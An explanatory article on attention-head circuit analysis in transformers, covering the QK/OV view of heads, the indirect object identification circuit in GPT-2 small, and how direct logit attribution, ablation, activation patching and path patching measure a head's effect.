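# Attention-head circuits in transformers and the move to feature-level analysis

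## What an attention head computes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which attention heads carry information from one word of a text to another. Head-level circuit analysis tries to explain a particular behaviour of a model by finding the heads that cause it, working out what each one does and tracing how they pass information to one another. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that reverse-engineers trained networks into steps a person can follow.

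The best-known result in the field concerns how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced that choice to 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Other researchers have since tested the account, automated the search that produced it and looked for the same heads in other models. Many now split heads into smaller parts called features, because a single head often does several things. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied the description of attention that most of this work uses.

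### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. A common word and the space before it usually form one token. Less common words can be split into several. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, the name Ralph is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Wang and colleagues used only names that fit in one token, so each mention of a person occupies one position.

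An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting value plus everything that earlier layers have written at that position. A layer can still cancel earlier content by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

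Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Only attention layers move information between positions, so if the model names Mary after the final "to", attention must have brought something about Mary to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) takes this division of labour as its starting point.

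MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as adding new concepts to the residual stream. Head-level analysis mostly leaves them out because Elhage and colleagues made much faster progress on heads. They called this omission a major weakness of their work, and later head-level studies have the same weakness.

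At the end of the model an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final stream into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total. Because the stream is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

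    logits = W_U × embedding + Σ over heads (W_U × head output) + Σ over MLPs (W_U × MLP output)

A researcher can therefore compute each head's direct contribution to the score of "Mary". In a model with no layers, only the first term remains, so at best the model can predict the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

Layer normalization rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it and once more before the unembedding. Most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the scaling factor cannot, because it depends on the whole vector. We can therefore write the output as a sum of separate contributions only if we treat the scaling factor as fixed for the given prompt.

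### Why the heads of a layer add up

GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads in each. The usual description of such a layer makes the heads look entangled. Each head produces a result vector r of 64 numbers, the layer stacks the 12 results into one vector of 768, and a single output matrix multiplies the stack. Elhage and colleagues cut that output matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and the multiplication becomes a sum:

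    [W_O¹ W_O² … W_O¹²] × (r¹, r², …, r¹²) = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + … + W_O¹²r¹²

The stacked version runs faster on hardware but is mathematically equivalent. Within a layer, no head's output depends on another's, so a researcher can delete one head without changing the outputs of the other 11. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses the same additive form to justify examining heads one at a time. Deleting a head may still change how heads in later layers behave, because they read the altered residual stream.

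### Where to look and what to write

For each position in the text, the destination, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, the sources. The weights are positive and add up to one. To get them, the head multiplies the destination's stream vector by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query, and each source's vector by a matrix W_K, which gives a key. Query and key have 64 numbers each, and their dot product is the attention score. Writing x_i for the stream at the destination and x_j for the stream at a source:

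    score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j,  where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

If x is the matrix with one column per position, the whole attention pattern is

    A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)

with the softmax taken over the sources, separately for each destination. In practice the model also divides each score by the square root of the key's length, here 8, and one can absorb that constant into W_QK. The separate query and key matrices have dropped out of the formula, and only their product affects the pattern.

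The other half of the head takes three steps. It multiplies each source vector by a matrix W_V to get a value, averages the values using the weights in A, and multiplies the average by W_O to return to 768 numbers. Those steps collapse into one line:

    h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j,  where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here A_ij is a single number, and W_OV is a fixed matrix applied in the same way to every source position. Mixing across positions multiplies x on one side and transforming each vector multiplies it on the other, so the order of the two operations doesn't matter. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as a QK circuit, which determines which positions it attends to, and a separate OV circuit, which determines what it writes from them. The QK and OV matrices are each 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, because each maps through a 64-dimensional space. A head can therefore read from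 and write to only a small subspace of the stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that barely overlap.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies the split with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model runs twice, the second time with every head's attention pattern frozen at its value from the first run. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens (layer normalization aside), so all the nonlinearity of attention lies in computing the patterns. Once the attention weight from a destination to a source is fixed, the source's effect on the output depends only on the source.

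The split also causes errors in the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a head that helps complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its OV circuit receives only "keep" as input, so it makes "mind" and "bay" more likely in both places. The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind, which their framework predicts.

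For heads in the first layer, researchers can express both circuits in terms of tokens. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E lists how strongly any token attends to any other, and W_U W_OV W_E lists how attending to any token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so researchers summarize them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyses the spectra of these matrices in a small model trained only on sentences of the Mary-and-John type. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying, where attending to a token raises that same token's logit. By this measure, which they considered imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copy.

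### A worked example

Suppose the destination is the final "to" and a head can attend to just two sources, "Mary" and "John", with scores of 2 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives 7.39 and 1, which sum to 8.39, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose also that the OV circuit copies names, so that full attention to a name would add 4 to that name's logit and nothing to the other's. The head then adds 0.88 × 4, or about 3.5, to the logit for "Mary" and about 0.5 to the logit for "John".

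| Scores (Mary, John) | Effect of full attention on a name's own logit | Weights | Change for "Mary" | Change for "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | +4 | 0.88, 0.12 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| 2, 2 | +4 | 0.50, 0.50 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | −4 | 0.88, 0.12 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

Raising John's score to 2 changes only the QK side. The head then copies both names equally and no longer helps the model choose between them. With the original scores, reversing the sign of the OV circuit leaves the attention pattern unchanged, but the head now makes the model more likely to predict "John". A real head spreads its attention over every token up to "to" and shifts thousands of logits, but the arithmetic is the same.

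### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to name the recipient, the person the sentence has mentioned only once. Four token positions matter: the indirect object (IO, "Mary"), the first and second mentions of the subject (S1 and S2, both "John"), and the last token of the prompt (END, "to"), where the model makes its prediction. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

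Wang and colleagues built their data by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100, along with places and objects. They used both orders of the two names in the opening clause, so a model could not succeed by always picking the first. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the IO name's logit minus the subject name's logit. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the IO name 99.3% of the time.

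A logit difference of 3.56 on a given prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It doesn't measure the probability of other words. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, and much of the rest went to continuations that were neither name. The difference is useful for circuit work because it cancels out anything that raises both names equally, such as a head that raises the logits of names in general. Also, because logits are sums, the difference splits into one contribution per component, as in the last column of the table above. The cancellation is also a drawback, because an account of the logit difference explains why the model chooses Mary over John but not why it produces a name at all.

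### Query, key and value composition

The toy head had a higher score for "Mary". In a real model, the information behind that score has to come from earlier heads, because the token at END is just "to", which doesn't indicate which name to avoid. A later head reads the stream through its query, key and value, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways one head's output can affect another's. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied an example of each in GPT-2 small. In the usual notation, head 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

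- **Query composition**: the earlier head changes what the later head looks for. Head 7.9 writes a signal at END that enters the query of head 9.9 and makes it attend less to "John".
- **Key composition**: the earlier head changes how a source position appears to the later head. One head marks each position with the token that came before it, and an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token, uses the mark to land on the token that followed last time.
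- **Value composition**: the earlier head changes what the later head picks up when it attends to a position. Head 3.0 writes at S2 that "John" is a repeat, and head 7.9 attends to S2 and carries the information to END.

Query and key composition change the later head's attention pattern, while value composition leaves it unchanged and combines two movements of information into one. The pair behaves like a single "virtual" head, whose pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information from two tokens back. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so a deep model could in principle have very many. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, virtual heads contributed little, and the important link was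 key composition with a head that attends to the previous token. A later correction for a software bug added a second link, to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for finding links between heads from the weights. The score is the size of the product of the earlier head's OV matrix and the later head's QK or OV matrix, divided by the sizes of the two matrices. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, whole-head scores were not reliably higher for pairs already known to interact than for random pairs. They saw a clear difference only after breaking each head's matrices into simpler components.

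### Circuits and features

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers think produces some behaviour. The choice of nodes has changed over time. The term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied the image classifier InceptionV1. In that paper, the nodes were features and the edges were the weights between them. For example, a neuron that detects cars responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top.

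Wang and colleagues used whole model components as nodes, mainly attention heads, and acknowledged that this was coarser. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so an edge can join a head to any head in a later layer. They tested a circuit by replacing the output of every component outside it with an average value and comparing the resulting logits with the full model's. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also treats a circuit as a sparse subgraph, and notes that heads and MLP blocks are still the common choice of node, with individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features as newer alternatives.

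A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one interpretable property, such as "this is a wheel" or "this name is a repeat". The direction need not line up with any single unit. InceptionV1, for example, has a car detector, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The shared features interfere little with each other as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. However, superposition makes the network harder to interpret, because it produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. If two connected neurons have five meanings each,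 the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They can then investigate which features a head responds to and which it writes, and can again use features as the nodes of a circuit, as Olah and colleagues did.

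### What an attention pattern leaves out

A head's attention pattern is the easiest part of it to inspect, and early studies looked at little else. They found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they stood for, and readers took the attention weights as an explanation of what the model did. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged that interpretation. It found that, across a range of language tasks, learned attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions.

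In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depended on the definition of explanation. They also showed that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the learned weights held something the alternatives lacked. Their tests used recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention mechanism, so the dispute does not carry over directly to a transformer with 144 heads. Still, evidence from transformers also supports the original criticism. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the ones whose removal did the most damage.

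An attention pattern can mislead because it shows only the QK side of a head. The first and third rows of the table above have identical patterns but opposite effects. Heads also tend to attend to a default token, often the first in the text, when no token is relevant. The attention weight on that token can be large while its value vector is close to zero, so the head moves almost no information.

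Composition causes a subtler problem, because the stream at a position may contain information from other positions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a clear case in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" that had no visible connection to it. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related features there, and the later head was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median was 0.27.

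Attention patterns are still useful for guessing what a head does, and Wang and colleagues used them at every stage of their work. To confirm a guess, they changed the head's output and measured the effect on the logit difference.

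## Measuring what a head causes: ablation, activation patching and path patching

Researchers can estimate a head's effect on the logit difference by calculating how much its output adds directly to the logits, or by changing the output and rerunning the model. The calculation needs only one run to cover every head, but it leaves out any effect a head has through later layers.

### Direct logit attribution

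The unembedding matrix W_U holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Putting one head's output in place of the whole stream gives that head's share of the logit difference:

    direct contribution of h = h(x)_END · (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]) / s

Here h(x)_END is what the head writes at the last token, and s is the final layer normalization's scaling factor for this prompt. Wang and colleagues left out the final normalization when they projected head outputs onto the names' vectors. The approximations of it that they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

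This method, direct logit attribution, also works on large models. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) describes a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. The 45 heads with the largest direct contributions explained 80% of the logits of the answer letters.

Direct logit attribution misses heads that work through other heads. The formula uses only what a head writes at END, so a head that writes at S2 scores zero even if the model can't solve the task without it. A head that writes at END can also score close to zero, because its output doesn't have to point towards either name if it works by changing where another head attends, as head 7.9 does to head 9.9. The score also leaves out whatever later MLP layers do with the head's output.

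### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers test how a head's output affects the rest of the model by replacing that output and running the remaining computation. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt.

Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when a name repeats and 4 when no name does. Zero ablation gives later layers a 0, which they never receive in normal use. If the model then does worse, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual value. Mean ablation gives them a 5, which is much closer to normal but may still be a value the head never produces. Resampling gives them a 4 or a 6.

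Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, so deleting it disturbs them even when the head carries nothing relevant to the task. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) uses resampling on the grounds that replacing activations with zeros or averages can move a model too far from activations it could actually produce.

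In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) show how much the choice of replacement output matters. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. They then replaced the output of head 5.6 with its output on a version of the prompt that had random noise added to the number's embedding. The rate fell to 82.5%, and the same treatment of head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When the replacement came from a prompt with a different number, the rates were almost unchanged, at 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers speculate that these heads help the model recognize that the token is a number, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. A study of how the model uses the size of N should therefore exclude both heads,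 which only the number swap does.

### The ABC prompts

Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names and keep everything else. They rewrote their prompts with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and replaced each ablated head's output with its average on these ABC prompts.

No name repeats in the ABC prompts, so averaging a head's output over them removes information about repetition, the position of the first mention and the identity of the names. The average keeps what the ABC prompts share with the IOI prompts, such as the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a head is writing some name. Averaging over the ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition signal, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and a head that signals only "a name has repeated" would give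 the same output on all of them.

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output at each position only over prompts from the same template. The tenth token may be a verb in one of the 15 templates and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would mix grammatical roles.

This choice of replacement limits which heads the circuit can include. A head that makes the model produce a name after "gave a drink to" does the same on ABC prompts, so mean ablation preserves its contribution and the head never appears in the circuit.

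### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. It uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a chosen way. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it again on one of them, replacing one component's output with its output from the other run. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, a research experiment usually repeats this across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

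A researcher can copy a clean output into a corrupted run to test whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, or copy a corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the clean output it replaces is necessary to keep the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call these denoising and noising, respectively.

The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that reads from A and B:

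- **C needs both A and B.** Corrupting any of the three in a clean run breaks the behaviour. In a corrupted run, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, and the same holds for B. Only restoring C works.
- **C needs either A or B.** Corrupting A alone in a clean run does nothing, because B still works. Only corrupting C breaks the behaviour. In a corrupted run, restoring any of the three brings it back.

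In transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head resembles the case where C needs both. Redundant heads, including some in GPT-2 small that compensate when others are missing, resemble the case where either is enough. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

When a researcher restores a component by copying its output from the clean run, that output already reflects everything the component read there. Even if restoring a late head brings back the whole behaviour, the head may depend on a dozen earlier heads whose effects are included in the copied output.

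For restoring experiments, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, follow Wang and colleagues in expressing the result as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

    recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference. A recovery of 1 means the patched run has the same LD as the clean run, and 0 means the patch did not change it. The value can fall below 0 if the component pushes the output away from the correct answer.

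### Origins in causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this kind of experiment from causal statistics to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In a standard example from causal statistics, a drug gives some patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the effect the drug has through the aspirin, called the mediator, from the rest of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated a changed word as the drug and a head or neuron as the aspirin.

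"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" gives an example in which a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these figures to 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to about 13. To measure how much of such a change runs through one component, the paper keeps the original word but gives the component the value it takes with the new word. The resulting change in the ratio is the natural indirect effect, which is what activation patching measures. The natural direct effect is the change in the ratio when the word changes but the component keeps its old value.

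To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and patched the heads' attention weights instead of their outputs. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. Across the models and datasets they compared, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%.

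The effects of patching individual components don't always add up to the effect of patching them together. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. When they restored several neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, depending on how many layers they restored. Patching one component at a time can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a group.

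### Path patching, step by step

Activation patching lets every later component respond to the change. It shows that head 7.9 matters but not whether its output goes straight to head 9.9 or passes through some other head on the way. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these routes. The method tests the connection between a sender, here head 7.9, and a receiver, here the query of head 9.9:

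1. Run the model on the original IOI prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the matching ABC prompt and record its activations there too, including the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output set to its ABC value and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, with that recorded query inserted into head 9.9. Compute everything else as usual and compare the logit difference with the original one.

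The freezing in step 3 ensures that the recorded query reflects only what arrives from head 7.9 without passing through another head. For example, head 7.9 might influence head 8.10, which might in turn influence head 9.9, but head 8.10 keeps its original output, so that route carries no change. Step 4 fixes only the query, so head 9.9 and all later components respond normally. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

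The receiver can also be a key, a value or the final residual stream. If it is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues started there, found the heads with the largest effects, and made those heads the next receivers, working back towards the input.

Step 3 freezes only attention heads. The model recomputes its MLP layers and layer normalizations, so a route from head 7.9 through an MLP layer to head 9.9 counts as direct because no other attention head lies in between. The effect measured for the sender therefore includes anything an MLP layer does along the way. That contribution may be considerable. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

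*The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, but notes that alone it only identifies important heads. To find out what a head does, researchers must still examine its attention pattern and output. Some researchers also use the name loosely. Africa, for example, applies it to a method that replaces a head's output and measures the total change in the logit difference, which is activation patching.

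### A toy network

To see how the measurements differ, suppose head A, a later head B and one MLP layer together produce the whole logit difference. On the original prompt, A writes 2 in favour of "Mary". The MLP layer reads A's output and adds half of it (1). Head B also reads A's output and adds twice A's output (4). The logit difference is therefore 7. On the ABC prompt, A writes 0, so the other two also write 0.

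| Run | A | MLP | B | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | – |
| Activation patching of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Path patching, A to logits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Path patching, A to B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation patching of B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Activation patching gives A an effect of 7 because it includes every route out of A. Path patching splits this into 3 for the direct route and 4 for the route through B. Direct logit attribution would give A only 2 because it leaves out the MLP layer's response. The activation patching results for A and B add up to 11, although the network's whole logit difference is 7, because B's contribution is counted for both heads.

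Now suppose A's output does not directly favour either name, and B uses it to produce the full 7. Activation patching A again gives a drop of 7, but path patching from A to the logits gives 0. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish mediation, where A acts only through B, from amplification, where A acts directly and B strengthens its signal.

The effects of different routes can also cancel out. If B subtracts 3 in the original network instead of adding 4, the logit difference is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Activation patching of A then shows no effect, while path patching shows a drop of 3 through one route and a rise of 3 through the other.

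The effects of the separate routes add up exactly here because every step is linear. Real heads compute their attention with a softmax, so their effects may not add up. However, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in their gender experiments added up to nearly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

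Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that handle which leader the sentence names. It misses any component that registers only that the answer is a country. They list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. If the clean prompt has the names Mary, John and John in that order, the options include:

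| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Bob | The names, but not which position repeats |
| Mary, John, Mary | Who the indirect object is and where that name stands |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | The names and whether any repeats |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with small changes to the prompt, which narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

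Zhang and Nanda measured the consequences on GPT-2 small. Using 500 prompts, they restored one head at a time in corrupted runs and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. The results depended on both the corruption and the metric:

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 becomes the IO name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
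| S2 becomes the IO name | Probability of IO | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| S1 and IO become random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO become random names | Probability of IO | 9.9 | none |

In Wang and colleagues' account, the main name mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and three of the four S-inhibition heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Changing S2 reveals those three S-inhibition heads but only one name mover, while changing S1 and IO reveals all the name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

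The second pattern makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears anywhere in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can change where name movers attend, but they still have no "Mary" to copy. Only restoring heads that write the name directly can bring it back. Neither experiment alone would have been enough to find the circuit, and Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding all of it required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

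Zhang and Nanda also tested adding random noise to a token's embedding, a popular way to corrupt a prompt without choosing a replacement word. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on S2, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a name swap, but only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful on some metrics, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words wherever possible.

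### How the metric changes the result

In the same experiments, the probability metric failed to detect head 11.10 under the first corruption and both harmful heads under the second. After S2 changes, the model gives the original IO name an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. A head needed a drop of about 2.7 points to count as detected, and head 11.10 caused a drop of 2.2. On ABC prompts, the probability starts at 0.05%, which leaves almost no room for a drop. The logit difference can fall below zero, and it still revealed both heads.

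Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5% in one context, and from 30% to about 76% in another. The same head can therefore look trivial or decisive depending on what the rest of the model contributes. Accuracy is worse for exploration because it changes only when the top answer changes, and a circuit usually has many components that can't change the top answer alone.

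The logit difference can mislead too. A corrupted model often gives the wrong name a high score, so a patch that damages the model can lower that score and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names' logits separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. One alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. It detects both helpful and harmful heads, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the choice between the names.

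### From single connections to sets of paths

Wang and colleagues tested connections from one sender to chosen receivers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They begin by writing the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to a residual stream, the output is

    f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

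where all four x's are normally the same prompt. To test the claim that f₁ ignores what f₀ writes, a researcher sets x₃ to another prompt and leaves the rest alone. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

Vig and colleagues changed a component and measured how far the output moved. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change everything that a hypothesis calls unimportant and expect no movement. They score the hypothesis by comparing the average change in the output with the change when every path under study receives the other prompt:

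    proportion explained = 1 − (change from the "unimportant" paths) / (change from all paths)

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The standard account, key composition with a head that attends to the previous token, explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. They then added paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and paths that let the model match several recent tokens instead of one. They also allowed for one head's tendency to repeat any earlier token that is likely to recur. With these additions, the account explained 73.5% of the effect.

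A set of paths can score highly and still be incomplete. If ten identical heads decided an answer by majority vote, any six of them would explain 100% of it. The score is also an average over the chosen prompts, so it can be high despite large errors on a few of them, and it does not measure performance on other kinds of text.

### A replication on an ordinary processor

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used activation patching to recover the main name movers in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on a CPU. The study paired prompts that differed only in their names, restored each head's clean output at END in the corrupted run, and measured the recovery. The scores were 1.02 for head 9.9, 0.32 for head 9.6, 0.11 for head 10.0 and −0.54 for head 10.7. Head 9.9 scored similarly with new places and objects (1.07) and with a reworded sentence (0.96).

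Head 9.9's score of 1.02 depends on earlier heads, because its restored output comes from a clean run in which they had already steered its attention to the right name. The score therefore doesn't show that the head can do the task alone. Munigety's conclusion that the experiment recovers the canonical circuit is too strong, because patching heads one at a time identified only four of the circuit's 26 heads, all at the output end. Because the paired prompts kept the repeated name in the same position, a head that signals only this position would write much the same output in both runs. Patching it would change little, so finding such heads requires a different corruption.

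The study also mislabels head 10.7 as a backup head, treating negative recovery as the sign of one. Wang and colleagues classify 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that attends to a name and lowers that name's score, not as one of their eight backup heads. A backup head does little while the name movers are working, so it should score near zero in this experiment, not −0.54. The confusion may arise because 10.7 lowers the correct name's score in the intact model but begins to raise it when researchers knock out the three name movers.

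## Heads that write the answer, oppose it or stand in for others

Half of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit contribute by writing directly to the logits at END. Three of them raise the score of "Mary", two lower it, and eight matter mainly when the first three are missing.

### Three heads that copy names

Wang and colleagues began by path patching from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 sharply increased it.

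At END, the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this on 500 samples, they compared each head's attention to a name with its direct contribution to that name's logit, adding up the attention to S1 and S2 for the subject. The correlation was above 0.81, so when a head attended more to "John", it also tended to contribute more to the logit for "John".

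This correlation could have a narrower explanation. By layer 9, earlier layers have added a lot to the stream at the position of "Mary", and a name mover might copy the name only because of something they write there in sentences of this kind. The copy score tests a head without that context:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer, before most of the model has acted on it.
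2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it gave that position all its attention.
3. Apply the final layer normalization and the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

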